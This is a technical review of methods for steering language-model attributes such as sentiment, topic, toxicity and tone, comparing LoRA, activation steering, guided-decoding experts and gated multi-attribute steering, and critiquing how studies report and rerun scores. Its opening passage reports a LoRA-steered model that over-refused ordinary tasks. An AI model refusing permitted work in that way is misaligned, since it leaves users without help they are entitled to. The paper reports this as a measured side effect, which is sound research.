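All four methods are about equally good at making a model refuse toxic requests, but they differ greatly in what else they change. A model that refused everything would presumably score perfectly on this target, and some of the steered models seem to have moved in that direction. When LoRA steered Llama 3.1 70B to refuse, its score on ordinary instructions fell by 46 points and its score on shifting text towards positive sentiment fell by 95. Fixed-strength steering lowered the same scores by 5 and 14 points. Reasonable refusals on these other tasks, such as declining to summarise sexual content, can't account for losses this large.

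For arithmetic, the order is almost reversed. Steering with a fixed strength often fails, while contextual steering and LoRA both succeed with little loss. The researchers did not measure side effects for vocabulary, so the high success of the two steering methods there could come with side effects that the table does not show.

LoRA's poor result for vocabulary may reflect the tiny training set. With 100 example answers instead of ten, LoRA's average success over all 11 tasks rose from 69% to 85%, slightly above contextual steering at 83%. With 450 examples, contextual steering was ahead again, by 84% to 81%. Raising LoRA's rank to 4 or 8 brought no consistent improvement. Contextual steering also started with an advantage because it learned its direction from labelled prompts that LoRA never used.

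### One adapter for several objectives

Guided decoding becomes expensive when a user wants several properties at once, because each usually needs its own expert. GenARM, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. It trains one language model per objective as an expert and combines them according to the user's preference weights p₁, p₂ and so on:

P(next token) ∝ P_base × P₁^(p₁/β) × P₂^(p₂/β) × …

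In the terms used above, each expert's score is the logarithm of its probability, and 1/β is the overall steering strength.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaced the separate experts with a single one whose adapter depends on the preference weights. They put a small square matrix M between the two thin ones:

W′ = W + sBM(p)A

Part of M is the same for every user, and a linear formula computes the rest from the weights p. Training repeatedly samples new values of p at random, so the expert learns to handle any mixture. In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, with three objectives and a total rank of 8, the adapter has 65,600 trainable parameters. Three separate LoRA adapters of the same rank would have 196,608 in total.

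Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM can still mix up features that belong to different objectives. Their expert computes one shared set of features, then scales and shifts each one by amounts that depend on the preference weights.

These papers test helpfulness and harmlessness instead of sentiment and toxicity, and reward models score the answers. They report hypervolume and mean inner product, and higher is better for both. Hypervolume is the area covered by the best trade-offs a method can reach. If one setting scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness and another scores 1 and 3, together they cover an area of 5, measured from zero. The mean inner product multiplies each score by the user's weight for it, adds the results and averages over many choices of weights. The table lists hypervolume first, and the base model is always Alpaca 7B.

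| Source of the figures | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM paper, 2025 | 99.3 / 0.80 | 113.4 / 2.59 | – |
| UniARM paper, 2026 | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| Common-agency paper, 2026 | 110.7 / 0.51 | 102.6 / 0.50 | – |

The third row comes from *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reran both older methods as baselines for its own. Like the other papers, it ranks its own method first. Of the two older methods, GenARM scored higher than PARM, and its lead in hypervolume was larger when the same experts guided a 65-billion-parameter model (262 against 222). The scores are clearly on a different scale from those in the other papers, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

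PARM's advantage over GenARM is therefore uncertain. It also shrank between the first two papers: PARM's mean inner product was 3.2 times GenARM's in the first and 1.5 times in the second. In the original test, Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two passes over the data and each GenARM expert for one, which may have helped PARM. In their second test, which added humour as a third objective, they trained both for one pass, and PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM.

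Only UniARM's developers have measured its lead over PARM. When they removed an extra training term, about 70% of the gain in hypervolume remained, so most of the gain seems to come from the new adapter. The extra term uses labels made from weighted reward-model scores, and reward models also grade the final answers, so the rest of the gain may partly be a closer fit to the grader.

The saving in computation is better supported, but it is smaller than Lin and colleagues suggest when they describe PARM as k times faster for k objectives. With three objectives, PARM generated 512 tokens in 39.0 seconds and GenARM took 48.4, so PARM was only 1.24 times as fast. The gain was small because the base model still has to run, and it had about 7 billion parameters while each expert had 1.1 billion. In Xie and colleagues' test, the experts were more than half the size of the base model, and using a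 single expert cut the time from 18.6 seconds to 8.7.

### Combining separately trained adapters

PARM and UniARM need training data for all the objectives at once. It would be more convenient to train one adapter for sentiment and another for topic, perhaps in different laboratories, and then load both. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, tested this on three base models, though not for toxicity, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form.

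Their most successful method adds the adapters' outputs:

h = Wx + s(B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + …)

They also tried averaging the outputs and averaging the adapters' weights. Adding worked well for adapters that control the same attribute. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding three sentiment adapters trained on different review collections gave an average control effectiveness of 94.7% on those collections, compared with 92.3% for the best single adapter.

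Part of that gain may come from applying a stronger adjustment. The sum of three outputs is exactly three times their average, so the two methods differ only in strength, and averaging reached just 89.2%. Lorandi and Belz say adding succeeds because it preserves what each adapter has learned, but averaging outputs preserves the same information. A single adapter with its scaling factor s tripled would be a useful comparison.

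Combining sentiment with topic was much less successful. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The sentiment and topic adapters were each trained on a mixture of datasets. Joint success is averaged over three prompt sets, and the last two columns show control of one attribute at a time on the 35 PPLM prompts.

| Adapters | Joint success | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
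| Sentiment only | 26.4% | 89.5% | 49.1% |
| Topic only | 24.0% | 52.1% | 66.5% |
| Sentiment and topic, outputs added | 26.8% | 75.6% | 58.2% |
| Three sentiment and two topic adapters, outputs added | 20.8% | 84.6% | 35.0% |

Adding the topic adapter to the sentiment adapter raised joint success by only 0.3 points. It also reduced sentiment control by 14 points, and topic control was 8 points lower than with the topic adapter alone. No way of combining the adapters, on any of the three base models, beat the better single adapter by more than 0.3 points. With eight possible pairs of sentiment and topic, joint success would be 12.5% by chance, so even the best of these results is poor.

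With all five adapters, topic control fell below that of the untrained model. The same happened on Llama 3 8B but not on Mistral 7B. The three sentiment adapters may have outweighed the two topic adapters. Adding the outputs of all five also moves the model's activations much further from their original values than any single adapter did in training.

Interference also affects skills unrelated to text attributes. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that merging four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B one after another reduced its accuracy on school arithmetic from 70.7% to 60.3% and on a programming test from 62.8% to 44.5%. When one of the four was defective, the loss in arithmetic roughly doubled to 21.7 points, so damage from a faulty adapter can be mistaken for interference between sound ones. Two merging methods that scale down or trim the adapters before combining them kept arithmetic accuracy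 within one standard error of the original model's.

Several adapters can also be trained together, as Zhu and colleagues did, with a small gate that learns to weight each one according to the kind of attribute requested. On instructions that specify both sentiment and topic, their system beat ordinary LoRA on four of five models, by up to 3.7 points, and lost by 1.6 points on the fifth. The gain does not come from the gate alone, because they also added training terms that keep different attributes apart. Their method also loses the convenience of loading adapters that other people have trained.

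## Controlling several attributes at once

Combining a sentiment adapter with a topic adapter weakened both kinds of control and barely raised how often outputs met both targets. Other steering methods have the same problem, but studies often score each attribute separately, which hides it.

### Joint success and average scores

If a share s of the texts has the right sentiment and a share t has the right topic, joint success J (the share with both) can be anywhere in this range:

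s + t − 1 ≤ J ≤ the smaller of s and t

An average of 75% is therefore compatible with any joint success from 50% to 75%.

Lorandi and Belz asked five systems for texts that combined one of two sentiments with one of four topics. The table shows their results in percent. The last column is the sentiment rate multiplied by the topic rate.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Joint success | Product |
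|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Multi CTG's average of 37.5% is what random guessing would achieve, since a guess is right half the time for sentiment and a quarter of the time for topic. Its joint success rate is also exactly what chance would give.

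In their discussion, Lorandi and Belz name PPLM as the best system on both average and joint success, but their results table shows Prior CTG ahead on both. The table is the better guide, though a lead of two points is small when the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1.3. The two systems may also have been given requests of unequal difficulty, because PPLM's only matching topics were in science and technology, the easiest of the four topics for every system.

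If success on sentiment and success on topic were independent, the joint success rate would equal the product of the two separate rates. All five systems are within two points of that product. A joint rate well above it would mean that the successes tend to occur in the same texts, perhaps because some outputs are broken and fail on both attributes. A joint rate well below it would mean that texts often achieve one attribute at the expense of the other.

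A joint rate close to the product of the two individual rates is only weak evidence that the attributes do not conflict. These figures pool eight combinations, so a positive gap for one can cancel a negative gap for another. The check is also less sensitive when both individual rates are high. If 90% of texts have each attribute, the product is 81% and the joint rate cannot be below 80%, so even the worst possible conflict would put the joint rate only one point below the product.

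### Why attributes interfere

Interference can also lower the individual rates used to calculate the product. Prior CTG got the topic right in 82.7% of texts when Lorandi and Belz requested only a topic, but in 64.9% when they also requested a sentiment. Its sentiment rate fell from 92.4% to 85.5%. If both rates had stayed the same, their product would have been about 76% instead of 55%.

Llama 2's success rates hardly changed when it had to meet both requests, falling from 89.1% to 87.6% for sentiment and from 56.0% to 55.7% for topic. Its joint success is low mainly because it is poor at topic control even on its own. Testing each system on one attribute at a time is the only way to tell whether low joint success comes from weak control of a single attribute or from difficulty combining them.

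Correlations in the training data are one source of interference. Business news is often about losses and inflation, so a module that learns "business" from news articles learns some negativity too. In *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) found that GeDi produced positive text 70.7% of the time when sentiment was the only request, but 57.6% when the text also had to be about business. Its success on business fell from 75.7% to 54.3%. All of Lorandi and Belz's systems also did worst on combinations that included business.

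In activation steering, the directions for two attributes can work against each other. The program adds both to the activation:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Suppose we steer two attributes at once by adding α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ to an activation, where v₁ and v₂ are vectors of length one for the two attributes and α₁ and α₂ are the steering strengths. If the cosine of the angle between the vectors is c, the activation moves α₁ + cα₂ units towards the first attribute. With both strengths at 4 and a cosine of −0.5, it moves 2 units instead of the intended 4. With a cosine of +0.5, it moves 6 units, which may be enough to damage the text.

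Perpendicular directions avoid this problem, but they can still interfere because the later layers process the sum of the two changes. Two perpendicular pushes of 4 units move the activation 5.7 units, further than either push did when the researcher tuned it alone. Using the same strength for every attribute makes the interference worse, since a formal tone may need a light push and humour a strong one. A fixed strength also applies the full push even when the text already has the attribute.

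### Averages and intersections

Gu and colleagues described the problem geometrically in 2022. They trained a network to turn each labelled sentence into a point in space, so that positive sentences form one cloud and sports sentences another. Earlier methods in effect aimed for the midpoint between the centres of the clouds, but if the clouds are lopsided, there may be no sentences of either kind there.

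For example, suppose the space is a line. Of 100 positive sentences, 90 are at position 0 and 10 at position 8. Of 100 sports sentences, 90 are at position 10 and 10 at position 8. The averages are 0.8 and 9.8, so the midpoint is 5.3, where there are no sentences. Positive sentences about sports are at 8.

Gu and colleagues' search starts from a candidate point, finds the K nearest sentences for each attribute, moves to the average of those sentences and repeats. If it starts at 7 with K = 10, it moves to 8, where the nearest sentences of both kinds are. With K = 100, it uses every sentence and moves to 5.3. A second network then turns the chosen point into a learned prefix that steers GPT-2.

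The experiments combined sentiment, topic and non-toxicity. The average of the three scores was 87.4% with K = 200, compared with 81.4% for GeDi. With K = 5,000, which amounts to using the midpoint, the average was 75.5%. The nearest settings on either side of 200 gave 84.0% and 85.7%, so the 87.4% may be partly due to picking the best of 18 settings.

Gu and colleagues do not report how often texts had all the requested attributes at once, but the limits given earlier are enough to compare the methods on positive texts about business. Their system's texts were positive 87.6% of the time and about business 91.7% of the time, so at least 79.3% had both attributes. At most 54.3% of GeDi's texts had both, and at most 41.7% of the texts from the best earlier prefix-based method did.

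This system is the Multi CTG that scored exactly at chance in Lorandi and Belz's test. Even weak control should score slightly above chance, so the result more likely came from a fault in the rerun, such as a request that never reached the model, than from weak control.

### MAT-Steer

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, replaced fixed strengths with gates. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns a direction θₜ for each attribute t, along with a gate Gₜ that sets the strength separately for every token:

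a′ = a + Σ Gₜ(a) θₜ, where Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ·a + bₜ)

Here, a is the token's activation, wₜ and bₜ are learned, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should be nearly open at "harmed" and nearly closed at "the". The method then rescales the activation to its original length, so several pushes together cannot make it longer.

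Training makes the steered activations of undesirable answers resemble the activations of desirable ones. It also penalises opening gates on answers that are already good, penalises opening many gates at once, and pushes the directions closer to perpendicular. When Nguyen and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, the penalty on opening many gates at once mattered most.

On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on a toxicity test from 48.1% to 57.6%. Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter on preferred and rejected answers reached 55.9%, and LITO, the strongest earlier steering method overall, reached 54.1%. MAT-Steer also scored highest on tests of truthfulness (61.9%) and social bias (60.3%), two to three points above LITO.

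These results show that one set of interventions can improve three attributes without the gains cancelling out. Each test scores a single attribute, so the results do not measure success on all three at once. The questions are also multiple choice, so the model only has to rank one given answer above another.

Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 grade generated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The answer with the higher average won each comparison. MAT-Steer won 55.8% of comparisons against LITO and 67.6% against a prompt containing examples. But an answer can win despite failing on one attribute. For example, an answer with four grades of 4 and a 0 for correctness averages 3.2 and beats an answer with a 3 in every category.

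### Gates trained together

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce MAT-Steer and found it hard to tune. The second attribute often had little visible effect, though they note that this does not show that MAT-Steer is ineffective in general. Their own method, published in October 2026, has a simpler training objective.

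The method builds on the contextual steering of Hsu and colleagues, which computes the steering strength from the activation. The direction for each attribute stays fixed, and only the gates are trainable. Each gate first trains alone on 60 examples. The gates for a particular combination then train together, with all the interventions switched on, because a gate trained alone has only learned from activations that no other attribute has altered.

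The main test paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as a formal tone, humour or avoiding toxicity. It covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A typical request was to answer a question in Polish and a formal tone. The table shows averages over the nine models on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | One attribute | Language and behaviour together |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 80.3 | 72.4 |
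| Constant strength | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained around a fixed first gate | – | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 |

Separately trained gates are the best method for controlling one attribute but perform worse than prompting for two. Training the gates together recovers nearly all of the lost performance. With three attributes at once, the jointly trained gates still score at least 80 on every model.

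Steering with two jointly trained gates also reduced accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests less than steering with two constant strengths. On two Llama models, average accuracy across four such tests was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with the gates and 41.6% with the constant strengths.

The score is a harmonic mean of language accuracy, success on the behaviour and, for most behaviours, relevance to the question. Gurgurov and colleagues average each component over all answers before combining them, which can hide failures, as it can with the AxBench grades. If the three components were simple shares of answers, a score of 82.5 would guarantee only that at least 47.5% of answers succeeded on all three. For constant-strength steering, that share could be at most 49.6%, so its disadvantage is almost certainly real. The same reasoning cannot settle the comparison with prompting.

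The judge's scores may also be biased towards the gates. For most behaviours, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers used to train the gates, and a smaller Qwen3 model graded the results. The larger judges that Gurgurov and colleagues used as a check were from the same family.

Results varied widely between behaviours. These are scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the nine languages:

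| Requested along with a language | Prompting | Constant strength | Gates trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 85 | 62 | 98 |
| Humour | 70 | 25 | 80 |
| No toxicity | 90 | 88 | 99 |
| Informal tone | 38 | 21 | 20 |

Models rarely write abuse in reply to ordinary questions, so the toxicity row mostly tests language control. In that row, prompting loses most of its points in Japanese, where it scores 39. The gates also did badly on informal tone alone, averaging 15 over the nine models, so interference does not explain their failure on it here.

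The directions for different attributes were nearly perpendicular, which confirms that separate directions are not enough for two attributes to combine well. Joint training changed the strengths instead. Both gates were more often strongly active at the same time and more often had opposite signs, so one could push towards its attribute while the other pulled back.

Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the combined push retained more of its strength after joint training. The ratio of its length to the sum of the two separate strengths rose from 0.77 to 0.79. But when the directions are perpendicular, this ratio depends only on how unequal the strengths are. It is 0.71 when they are equal and approaches 1 when one is much larger, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean less cancellation.

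### Requests as points in a space of attributes

Joint success requires a yes or no for each attribute, which suits "about sport" better than "slightly more formal". It also ignores changes that nobody asked for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measure both the degree of change and unrequested changes by treating a text as a point whose coordinates are its attributes. They use reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each computed by a formula and scaled from 0 to 1. Using formulas avoids mistaking classifier errors for steering errors, although a formula for formality captures only part of what people mean by it.

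A rewriting request has a starting point z₀ and a target z\*, and the model's answer lands at ẑ. The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z\*. Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the part of the error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. It measures how far the model fell short or overshot.
- Orthogonality is the part at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the actual move. It measures side effects.

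Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. If only difficulty were measured, this rewrite would appear nearly successful.

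A benchmark built from real conversations will contain few requests for text that is more formal and shorter, because people seldom ask for that combination, though they often ask for text that is more formal and longer. Chang and colleagues instead took texts from news, Reddit, novels and plot summaries, reweighted them to cover the attribute space evenly, and drew the targets at random. Their main test has 64 texts with 32 targets each, and each target changes three of the four attributes.

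Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for picking attribute levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.72, the lowest of any model tested. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions of change, so 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Steps in random directions through four dimensions would have a median of about 0.91. Larger models were better at changing an attribute by the right amount but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. The models tested date from 2023 to 2025, so these scores may not hold for current ones.

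Errors were larger when requests went against the usual correlations between attributes. Llama 3.3's median error was 0.40 when it had to raise or lower both reading difficulty and formality, and 0.54 when it had to raise one and lower the other.

More detailed prompts mainly reduced miscalibration. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median error (0.404) than GPT-4.1 with one attempt (0.429). So the model can produce better rewrites, but they are rare, and each doubling of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

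Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on only two attributes, difficulty and formality, asking it to change one at a time. The table shows mean scores, and lower is better.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
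| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on only one part of the error made the other part much worse. Training on the whole error worked best but did not reduce side effects. The paper's text gives an orthogonality of 0.121 after training, but in the table that figure is for the best of 128 attempts. The untrained model's figure is low partly because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and a copy has no side effects.

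Chang and colleagues say the trained model controls the two attributes more independently, citing a gap in orthogonality between matching and opposed requests that shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. Most of that change came from worse performance on matching requests, the easier kind. Their orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while that of opposed requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

### A hard case: negative but not toxic

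Negative sentiment and toxicity also tend to occur together, so a request for text that is negative but not toxic runs against a correlation. A harsh film review can be civil, but reviews and insults share words such as "pathetic" and "garbage". A module that suppresses toxicity may therefore suppress criticism too, and one that promotes negative sentiment may promote abuse.

Gu and colleagues' detailed results include this combination. The table averages them over four topics. Non-toxicity is based on Perspective API.

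| Method | Negative texts, when requested | Non-toxicity with negative sentiment | Non-toxicity with positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 91.1% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Contrastive Prefix | 69.7% | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 85.3% | 85.7% | 95.8% |

The large drop in non-toxicity that Gu and colleagues attribute to negative sentiment occurs mainly with their own method. GeDi loses only 1.4 points and also produces more negative text. Gu and colleagues' method has the best average over all attributes but is the least successful at keeping negative text non-toxic.

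Results also depend on the topic. When Gu and colleagues' system was directed to write negative texts about business, 99.9% were negative and non-toxicity was 96.8%. For science and technology, the figures were 92.8% and 81.7%. Negative texts about business, such as complaints about falling profits, evidently need fewer harsh words.

Some of the drop may also come from the scorer, Perspective API, which may have penalised some texts for being harsh or for describing violence. Human raters judged a sample of texts from all the combinations and gave Gu and colleagues' system the best score for non-toxicity, 4.71 out of 5, compared with 4.59 for GeDi. These ratings are not broken down by sentiment, so they cannot be used to confirm this explanation.

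One way to handle such requests is to penalise changes in attributes that should stay the same. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *C3TG*, have a language model write a draft and then rewrite it in up to three stages, while classifiers score each version. The system tries to minimise

E = Σ αᵢ |Cᵢ − Tᵢ| + Σ βⱼ |Cⱼ − Cⱼ′|

The first sum measures how far each requested attribute's score Cᵢ is from its target Tᵢ. The second measures how far the other attributes have moved from their scores Cⱼ′ in the previous version. The weights are α and β.

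Suppose a draft scores 0.5 for negativity and 0.1 for toxicity, the target for negativity is 0.9, and all weights are 1. A rewrite with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 hits the target but has E = 0.5, because toxicity rose by 0.5. A milder rewrite with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 is better, with E = 0.1. However, the penalty counts only the increase from the previous version. If toxicity rises by 0.1 in each of three rewrites, each rewrite is penalized by only 0.1, although the total rise is 0.3. Giving toxicity its own target of zero would prevent this.

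Guided decoding could test the combination directly. With Liu and colleagues' formula, a program can add the scores of a negative-sentiment expert and a non-toxicity expert to the same logits, each with its own strength. An experimenter could vary both strengths and count the texts that are both negative and non-toxic. Comparing the toxic share among all the negative texts with the same share for the unsteered model would show whether the non-toxicity expert removes abuse or merely makes the text less critical.

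## Why scores from different studies do not compare

Published scores for the same steering method can differ widely. In the original sentiment test by Liu and colleagues, DExperts produced the requested sentiment 95.4% of the time on neutral prompts. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) ran it as a baseline and reported 64.7%. In the 2026 comparison by Lorandi and Belz, DExperts scored 50.5%.

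| | Original test, 2021 | Re-run, 2022 | Re-run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95.4% | 64.7% | 50.5% |
| Base model | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
| Prompts | 5,000 neutral openings | "My dog died" and "The food is awful" | 5,000 neutral openings |
| Requested sentiment | Positive and negative | Positive | Positive and negative |
| Texts per prompt and sentiment | 25 | 50 | 3 |
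| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Candidate tokens | Nucleus sampling, 0.9 | Top 100 | Nucleus sampling, 0.9 |
| Classifier | DistilBERT | One trained on IMDb reviews | Average of three |
| Steering strength | 3.2 in either direction | Best of a series | Listed as 0 |

The prompts probably explain much of the gap between the first two scores. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 50.0% for positive text in the 2021 test but 24.9% in the 2022 test, and DExperts raised those scores by 44 and 40 points. These gains are much closer than the DExperts scores themselves, though that may be partly luck because the tests differed in so many other ways. Gu and colleagues also used the classifier's probability that a text is positive, while Liu and colleagues counted labels, so a text with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.6 to Gu's total and 1 to Liu's.

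### What has to match

To attribute a difference in scores to the steering method, researchers need to keep the following the same:

- the base model, because models differ in how often they show the attribute without steering;
- the prompts, including the rule for selecting them;
- the decoding settings, meaning the sampling method, the number of candidate tokens, the length of the text and the number of continuations;
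- the post-processing, such as whether the classifier reads the prompt along with the continuation;
- the classifier, its version and its threshold;
- the tuning effort, meaning how many settings the researchers tried for each method and on what data.

Someone choosing a finished system can relax the first condition. If a prompted 70-billion-parameter model writes better positive text than a steered GPT-2, a user may not care why. But that comparison can't show whether prompting is the better steering method.

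Post-processing gets little attention but can decide a result. Lorandi and Belz put the name of the requested attribute in front of the prompt for CTRL and PPLM, and removed it before scoring. If they had left it in, the sentiment classifier's input would have included the word "positive" at the start of the texts meant to be positive. PPLM's base model apparently did have that word in its input while generating. PPLM does not need the word because a classifier steers it, so including the word may have inflated its score.

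A results table from October 2026 breaks several of these conditions at once. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, introduce NeuroSteer, a form of activation steering. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and amplifies the features that are more common in text with the desired attribute. They ran it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Their figures for unsteered GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2021 to the last digit, and Liu and colleagues had used GPT-2 Large. These are some of the results for positive steering on negative prompts:

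| Method | Base model | Positive rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | GPT-2 Large | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| DExperts, large experts | GPT-2 Large | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| NeuroSteer, strength 0.1 | GPT-2 Small | 35.5% | 27.3 |
| NeuroSteer, strength 0.6 | GPT-2 Small | 98.4% | 33.8 |
| Unsteered | Gemma 2 2B | 41.0% | 16.2 |
| NeuroSteer, strength 0.5 | Gemma 2 2B | 59.0% | 15.4 |

Chen and colleagues calculate NeuroSteer's gains on GPT-2 Small from GPT-2 Large's positive rate of 0.0%. GPT-2 Large scores zero because Liu and colleagues used its own continuations to choose the prompts. GPT-2 Small would presumably continue some of them positively. The error from using another model's baseline could be large, since unsteered Gemma already scores 41.0%. NeuroSteer on Gemma has a higher positive rate than DExperts, but it adds 18 points to its own baseline, while DExperts adds 36.

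The 98.4% on negative prompts is also odd because NeuroSteer scores almost the same, 98.0%, on neutral prompts at the same strength. Every other method in the table does much worse on negative prompts. NeuroSteer may override the prompt, but a difference in the prompts or the scoring could produce the same pattern. Running DExperts in NeuroSteer's own test would help show which explanation is right.

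The same table shows why tuning effort matters. On neutral prompts, a low-rank adapter for positive sentiment produces positive text only 26.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the unsteered model. Training towards positive text should not make text more negative, so this adapter was probably faulty or badly tuned. Outperforming it is almost no evidence that a method is better than low-rank adapters in general.

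### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz tried to remove such differences by running the systems themselves. In September 2023 they searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, and narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found, without duplicates | 380 |
| About controlled text generation | 201 |
| Proposing a new model or control method | 110 |
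| Controlling sentiment, topic or keywords | 44 |
| With published code and trained models | 10 |
| With compatible topic labels | 8 |

They then added two prompted models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, and two systems that most of the selected papers used as baselines but that came from outside the archive, bringing the total to 12. They had excluded 34 of 44 papers because code or models were missing, so the results cover only the minority of methods that outsiders can run.

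The four prompt sets were the 35 PPLM prompts, the 5,000 neutral OpenWebText prompts, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. For each prompt, a system generated one text per requested value (for example, one positive and one negative) with each of three random seeds, so each sentiment system generated about 43,000 texts. Three classifiers scored each text for sentiment or topic. The overall averages weight each prompt set by its size, so the OpenWebText prompts account for 69% of each average and the PPLM prompts for 0.5%.

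The researchers intended to run each system with the default settings from its own paper, though they apparently did not for DExperts. Using published defaults avoids favouring whichever method the researchers know how to tune, but the systems still run under quite different conditions. The specialised systems used GPT-2 in three sizes, among other models. DExperts and DisCup wrote up to 20 tokens, GeDi up to 100 and CTRL up to 256. These different lengths also make running times hard to compare. DExperts took 0.19 seconds per text and GeDi 2.84, but GeDi's texts could be five times as long.

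For six of the systems, the researchers could compare their results with those in the original paper on a shared prompt set, which gave eight pairs of scores.

| System | Attribute | Prompts | Original score | Re-run score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | PPLM | 99.7% | 91.6% | −8.1 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | PPLM | 80.1% | 64.9% | −15.2 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | PPLM | 78.8% | 82.2% | +3.4 |
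| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | PPLM | 52.1% | 65.2% | +13.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | OpenWebText | 95.4% | 50.5% | −44.9 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | OpenWebText | 94.3% | 92.2% | −2.1 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | PPLM | 97.8% | 89.7% | −8.1 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | PPLM | 49.1% | 76.5% | +27.4 |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between original and re-run scores was 0.31, well short of the roughly 0.71 needed for statistical significance with only eight pairs. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims "may substantially misrepresent true system capabilities". They may be right, but the DExperts pair and both CAT-PAW pairs are poor evidence for this.

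### The DExperts result

DExperts almost certainly ran without any steering. Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists its settings, and the steering strength α is 0.0. With α = 0, the DExperts formula becomes

softmax(z + 0 × (z⁺ − z⁻)) = softmax(z)

which is the base model. Liu and colleagues used +3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. The other listed settings read like the options of a command-line script, so zero may have been a default that nobody changed.

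The scores fit this explanation closely. A system that ignores the requested sentiment averages exactly 50%, because its success rates are p for positive requests and 1 − p for negative ones, where p is the share of its texts that are positive. This holds for any set of prompts. It also holds for any classifier, because labeling too many texts positive raises the first rate by as much as it lowers the second. Over all four prompt sets, the three classifiers gave DExperts 50.5%, 50.3% and 50.4%. Their scores for GeDi differed by up to 17 points.

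A different mistake would also give an average of about 50%. If the researchers had used +3.2 for both requests, roughly 94% of the texts would have been positive in both cases, giving 94% success on positive requests and 6% on negative ones. Separate scores for the two directions would show which mistake occurred, but the zero in the appendix makes the first mistake much more likely.

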